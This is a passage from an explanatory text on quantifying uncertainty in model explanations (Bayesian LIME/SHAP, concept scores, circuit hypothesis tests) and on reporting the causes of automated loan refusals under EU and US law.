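The certified circuits were also smaller. On ImageNet photographs, they reached 95% accuracy, against 83% for ordinary circuits about twice their size. On the John and Mary task, they matched the ordinary circuits' perfect accuracy with 58% fewer connections. The guarantee covers only changes to the dataset, so the method will still certify a mistake that the search makes on every subset.

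### Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP

LIME and the sampling version of SHAP estimate their scores from a limited number of altered inputs, so a second run can rank the inputs differently. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, put intervals around the scores. They model the output for an altered input z as

y = φ·z + ε

where φ contains the scores and ε is the error of the linear formula, with a variance that grows for inputs the method weights less. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution for each score. Its average is the ordinary LIME or SHAP score, and its spread shows how much the score might change with more altered inputs.

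With 100 altered inputs, the 95% intervals of BayesLIME contained the reference score 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the dataset. For BayesSHAP, the figure was 87.9% to 98.4%. The method also estimates how many altered inputs a chosen margin W will require in total:

N = 4v / [w̄ × (W/1.96)²]

where v is the weighted squared error of the linear formula in a trial run and w̄ is the average weight. With v = 0.05 and w̄ = 0.5, a margin of 0.1 takes about 154 altered inputs, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 615.

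Slack and colleagues report that their explanations were on average 53% more stable than those of LIME and SHAP when the input changed slightly. The intervals probably don't explain this, because the Bayesian and original versions give the same average scores when they use the same altered inputs. The Bayesian versions in that test also chose their altered inputs differently, concentrating on those whose outputs the linear formula predicted with the least certainty.

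The reference scores came from the same methods with 10,000 altered inputs, so the intervals show how close a short run is to a long one, not whether the score is relevant to the user's question. In the earlier example with two identical inputs, conditional SHAP gives the unused input 0.25 and interventional SHAP gives it 0. With enough computation, the interval around either value would be very narrow. Slack and colleagues also note that their methods are still vulnerable to the manipulation that works on ordinary LIME and SHAP, and that a linear formula may fit a curved function badly.

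Newer methods put intervals around other quantities. *φ-Table* (2025) selects inputs with SHAP, fits a regression to the model's output, and reports standard errors and p-values for the coefficients. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives intervals with finite-sample guarantees for whole types of data, such as images or text, rather than for single inputs. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) compares its intervals with how scores vary when the model is retrained on bootstrap samples. This variation matters to a scientist who wants a finding to hold for other models trained on similar data, but less to a refused applicant, because only one model made the decision.

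### Concept explanations

Concept explanations score ideas that people can name, such as "grass" or "water", by their importance to a model's label for an image. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, identify two reasons why these scores are unreliable. The test images may not contain the concept, or the concept may be hard to read from the model's activations. Their method, U-ACE, estimates how strongly each concept is present in an image, with a margin of error, and then fits a regression that trusts noisy concepts less. In a simplified case, a concept's score is

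a/(b + λσ²)

where a/b is the score without noise, σ² is the noise and λ sets how strongly noise counts against the concept. If a and b are both 1 and λσ² is 4, the score falls from 1 to 0.2.

Piratla and colleagues explained one scene-recognition model using two different image collections. On a scale from 0 to 1, a concept's importance rank shifted between the collections by an average of 0.19 with their method, U-ACE, and by 0.32 to 0.41 with three other methods. In another test on 40 kinds of object, U-ACE ranked a known misleading cue, such as a door in pictures of doormats, among its top ten concepts for 25 of them, compared with 22 and 14 for the other two methods tested.

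U-ACE relies on a second model that links images with text, and it doesn't account for what that model fails to recognise. Its ranking also places concepts near zero whether they are missing from the images or unimportant. Only the intervals distinguish the two cases, so an investigator who publishes the ranking should also publish the intervals.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A bootstrap shows whether a circuit is stable, but a stable circuit may still explain little. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test three properties of an ideal circuit:

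- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of the remaining network is unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** every connection matters more than a connection added at random.

Two circuits built into networks by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, one passed independence and minimality, one passed only minimality, and two passed none. One of those two, the circuit for the John and Mary task, could lose about 20% of its connections with little effect. Even so, it reproduced the full model's behaviour better than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections. Like the p-value described earlier, this is a comparison with a null model, and it shows that a circuit can be far better than chance without being complete or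 free of redundant parts.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often a bad circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests. A circuit passes when the data don't show a difference, so passing is easier with a small dataset. Suppose a circuit does worse than the model on 80% of examples, and the equivalence test allows up to 60%. With ten examples, a test at the 5% level rejects the circuit only if it does worse on at least nine, so the circuit would pass about 62% of the time. With 100 examples, it would pass less than 1% of the time.

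## Writing the report

People who read an explanation of a decision usually did not see the tests the explanation is based on. An applicant may use it to decide whether to complain, and an engineer to decide what to repair. To judge the explanation, they need to know how the investigator reached the conclusion and what could still be wrong with it.

### What the report should contain

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a reporting workflow for research on model internals, and most of it also applies to a disputed decision. The list below adapts that workflow and adds the second and ninth items, because a researcher can usually rerun the model, while the investigator of a past decision depends on the records someone kept.

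1. The question. The report names the decision, the output it explains and the alternative, such as "why a refusal, when the same request in formal wording might have succeeded?"
2. The records held and missing. Readers can then check whether a missing entry could have separated the explanations that remain.
3. The method and its settings. "SHAP" is too vague, because its two versions can give opposite answers. For an ablation, the report states what replaced the component's output. It also gives the result of the same analysis on a null model.
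4. The level of evidence: an association, the effect of a change, or a counterfactual about this one decision.
5. The unexplained remainder, meaning the part of the model's behaviour that even the best explanation of the chosen kind gets wrong.
6. The uncertainty, as a range for each figure, with a note of which kinds of error the range includes.
7. The rivals not excluded. If several explanations fit, the report gives all of them and does not pick one.
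8. The scope: the inputs, model version and assumptions for which the conclusion holds.
9. What would change the conclusion. The investigator names a result that would lead them to withdraw it.

An investigator can still choose a question, or a short list of possible causes, that leads to the explanation they prefer. The workflow does not prevent this, but it requires them to disclose the choice. If they considered only three causes, the report should present that list as an assumption.

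The extra work is often modest. Resampling can reuse saved activations, and several null models need only one more pass through the network. The workflow exempts exploratory work, so a report can include an untested idea if the idea is labeled as a hypothesis.

### Wording that matches the evidence

Careful tests can still produce a misleading report if the verbs are too strong.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
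|---|---|---|
| In the log, refusals are more common among casual applications | "Casual wording is associated with refusal" | "Casual wording leads to refusal" |
| Repeated runs with only the wording changed | "Changing the wording changed the refusal rate" | "The wording is why this applicant was refused" |
| An exact rerun of this decision with only the wording changed | "With formal wording, this decision would have been different" | "Formal wording gets loans approved" |
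| Removing one component had no effect | "Removing this component alone did not change the output" | "This component plays no part" |
| The model's reasoning mentions the loan's purpose | "The model's reasoning cites the purpose" | "The model refused because of the purpose" |

Adding "may" or "could" to a strong claim does not make it useful. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, imagine someone waiting at a cinema for a friend, Dave, whose partner suggests that he could have a work emergency. This fits the facts, but so do a traffic jam and a sick relative, and each would call for a different plan. "The wording may have caused the refusal" is equally unhelpful unless the report also states what the investigator tested and which other causes remain.

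### One refusal, reported twice

Here is an invented report on a refused vacation loan:

> The model refused the loan because it believes that people who borrow for vacations are irresponsible. Its reasoning proves this, and a SHAP analysis confirmed that the loan's purpose was the decisive factor. The model makes this decision in layer 20, where a probe predicts refusals with 90% accuracy. The tone of the application played no part, since the model never mentioned it. If the applicant had asked for money to repair a roof, the model would have approved the loan.

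Suppose the lender still has the model and runs it 400 times on each of five versions of the application. A better report would then be possible:

> The model refused this application on 3 March, and its written reasoning cited the loan's purpose. In new runs, the same model refused the original application 60% of the time. It refused 32% of the time when the loan was for a roof repair, and 40% of the time when the same request was worded formally. An equally extensive rewrite that stayed casual was refused 58% of the time. The loan's purpose therefore raised this applicant's chance of refusal by about 28 percentage points (95% interval: 21 to 35), and the casual wording raised it by about 20 (13 to 27). With both changed, the model still refused 15% of the time, for reasons the lender has not identified. The lender did not keep the random seed, so it cannot tell whether either change would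 have reversed the decision of 3 March. These results cover one application and one version of the model. If a second writer's formal version did not lower the refusal rate, the lender would withdraw the conclusion about wording.

| First version | Why it changed |
|---|---|
| "because it believes" | Nobody tested how the model behaves when its information about borrowers changes. The runs support a claim about the loan's purpose, which needs no belief. |
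| "Its own reasoning proves this" | The reasoning suggested a cause, and the roof-repair version tested it. |
| "a SHAP analysis confirmed" | The score depends on a reference population that the report didn't name. The new runs measure the effect directly, so the score is unnecessary. |
| "makes this decision in layer 20" | The probe shows that someone can predict refusals from the layer. Nobody changed the layer to see whether the decision depends on it. |
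| "played no part" | The model's silence was weak evidence, and the formal version contradicted it. |
| "would have approved" | The model refused the roof-repair version in almost a third of runs. |

The second version's findings alone are about 50% longer than the first version, and its limits add more. For the applicant, the lender could begin with two sentences saying that both the purpose and the casual wording made a refusal more likely, and that changing either would improve the chances of approval without guaranteeing it.

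### When nobody can determine the cause

Sometimes the writer should report that the cause cannot be determined. This happens when two or more explanations would have left the same record and nobody can run a test to distinguish them. Suppose a supplier has withdrawn a lender's model and deleted its weights. In the surviving log, every casually worded application is for a vacation and every formally worded one is for something else. The model refused the casual ones more often, but nobody can tell from the log whether it responded to the wording, the purpose or both. Someone applying through a similar model would not know which to change.

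When the evidence doesn't settle the cause, the report should still name the causes that remain, any that the investigator ruled out, and the missing item that would have decided between those left. A lender that reads "The cause was the purpose, the wording or both, and a copy of the model would have settled which" has a reason to keep copies in future, which the word "inconclusive" alone wouldn't give it.

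A lender that still has the model but hasn't run it can report only that it has not determined the cause.

### What the law asks for

Several laws require companies to explain automated decisions. They differ in who receives the explanation and how closely it must follow the model.

| Rule | What it requires | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Enough transparency to interpret the system's output | Companies that use a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for lending |
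| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Documentation of the system's general logic and of measures that help people interpret its outputs | Authorities | 2 December 2027 for lending |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | 2 August 2026, with the limits below |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic involved | The person affected | Already in force |
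| US Regulation B | The principal reasons for a refusal | The credit applicant | Already in force |

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include models that assess people's creditworthiness. It did not postpone Article 86, so the Act's general starting date applies to that article. But the rules that define high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate 2030 deadline for systems meant for public authorities. Read literally, this exemption covers the models that private lenders use today, so Article 86 may have little practical effect before the end of 2027.

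None of the three provisions requires a causal test. Article 86, as Mahale quotes it, provides for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system". A company could describe that role correctly by saying that a score below 600 leads to refusal, without explaining what lowered the score. Annex IV covers the system in general, and a company that used a circuit to describe it would face the instability that Mahale measured.

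The GDPR currently gives applicants more. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment rated her too great a risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good.

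The judges ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that the Austrian court could accept an account of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described, the company also had to explain the difference.

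The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, so a plausible story that fits the result would not be enough. The suggestion about different data comes close to requiring a cause, since it involves describing what the model would have done with another input. A company can find this out by running the model again. The ruling covers decisions made solely by automated means, while Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output.

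### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, or tell them how to get those reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose a factor that was a principal reason even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear, but need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may cite "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

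The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 100:

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
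| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 58 |
| Debt | 25 | 40 | 37 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 102 | 115 |

In the first comparison, debt is the main reason because the applicant's debt score is 15 points below average. In the second, the main reason is payment history, with a gap of 18 points. Both methods are acceptable. In a simple points system, these gaps also have a causal meaning, because raising the debt score to 40 would add 15 points to the total. But that would bring the total only to 95, and raising payment history to 58 would bring it only to 98. A notice can therefore correctly name the largest shortfall even if closing that gap alone would not have led to approval.

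A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender that uses one needs another way to rank the factors, such as feature attribution. The lender then faces the same choice between two averages when it picks a baseline for the attribution.

Lenders still have a duty to give reasons, but the CFPB has withdrawn much of the guidance about it. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) advised that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using AI could not rely on a standard checklist when the listed reasons were inaccurate. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025 along with 65 other documents, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*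 (2025) describes the withdrawals as not necessarily final.

The regulation still requires accuracy. Under the text that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026, a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason on a form if that was not the factor it used. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists the three main changes that took effect in July 2026, none of which concerns these notices. A lender that cannot determine why its model refused someone therefore has a legal problem, even if its internal report admits the uncertainty.

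### Do after-the-fact reasons serve the purpose?

Babic and Cohen argue that explanations from methods such as LIME cannot serve the purposes of these laws. People ask for reasons so that they can plan, check the real grounds of a decision, and judge whether anyone deserves blame. A simplified model built after the decision gives only one of many accounts that fit the result.

One example is an invented law school that admits students using a neural network trained on grades and test scores. A straight line approximates the network well for average applicants. For an applicant with a test score of 175, the line implies that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, but the network requires about 3.4. If she were rejected and relied on the line, she could reapply with a 3.2, confident of a place, and be rejected again.

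LIME would normally fit a new line near this applicant, which should reduce the error. Babic and Cohen reply that this makes matters worse, because each applicant then receives a different formula. They compare it to a man whose date rejects him for being under six feet tall and then starts seeing someone who is 5′8″. The comparison is only partly fair, because if the network's boundary is curved, an extra tenth of a grade point matters more for some applicants than for others, and two different local explanations can both be correct. The planning objection is stronger, because the applicant can't know how far from her scores the line remains accurate.

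Babic and Cohen would rather have lenders and schools use models people can read directly, and accept any loss of accuracy. In their example, the readable model misclassifies 9 of 150 students, and the network misclassifies 6.

Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) defends explanations made after the fact. A driver can truthfully explain that the engine died because they forgot to press the clutch, without mentioning the physics. On this view, leaving out details does no harm unless it changes the recommended intervention. A good explanation identifies a change that the person can make and that would have produced the desired result. Doubling a down payment would not qualify for most applicants, though some could do it easily.

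The two positions are closer than they look, because both judge an explanation by whether it correctly tells people what to change. A school can check this by running the network on the applicant's file with her grade average changed to 3.0. If the network still rejects the file, the school should not send the explanation. If the network accepts it, the explanation gives the applicant a true statement about the model that rejected her, which is what a right to explanation most needs to secure. Other changes, such as a higher test score, might also have worked, and the check does not settle questions of blame.

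### How readers respond

Readers may accept a reason without examining it. In a 1978 experiment, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people using a university photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 93% if told "because I have to make copies", and 94% if told the person was in a rush. When the person had twenty pages, 24% agreed whether they were given no reason or told about making copies, and 42% agreed if told about the rush. The experiment had only 120 participants in six groups, but it suggests that a low rate of complaints is poor evidence that a company's explanations are good, especially when little is at stake.

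More detail can also make errors harder to spot. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model used two or eight facts about each apartment, and its formula was either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting what the model would do. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to process. The CFPB similarly advises that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

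Companies can probably admit uncertainty without losing much of their readers' trust. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 5,780 people in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than figures. This is a reason to write "13 to 27 percentage points" rather than "there is some uncertainty about the size of the effect".

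Expressing uncertainty can also improve readers' decisions. Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

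These experiments used photocopier requests, prices, news and medical answers, so their results may not apply to a letter about a refused loan. A lender can find out by showing a draft to a few applicants and asking what they would change before reapplying. If they name something that had no effect in the lender's own runs, the letter needs rewriting.
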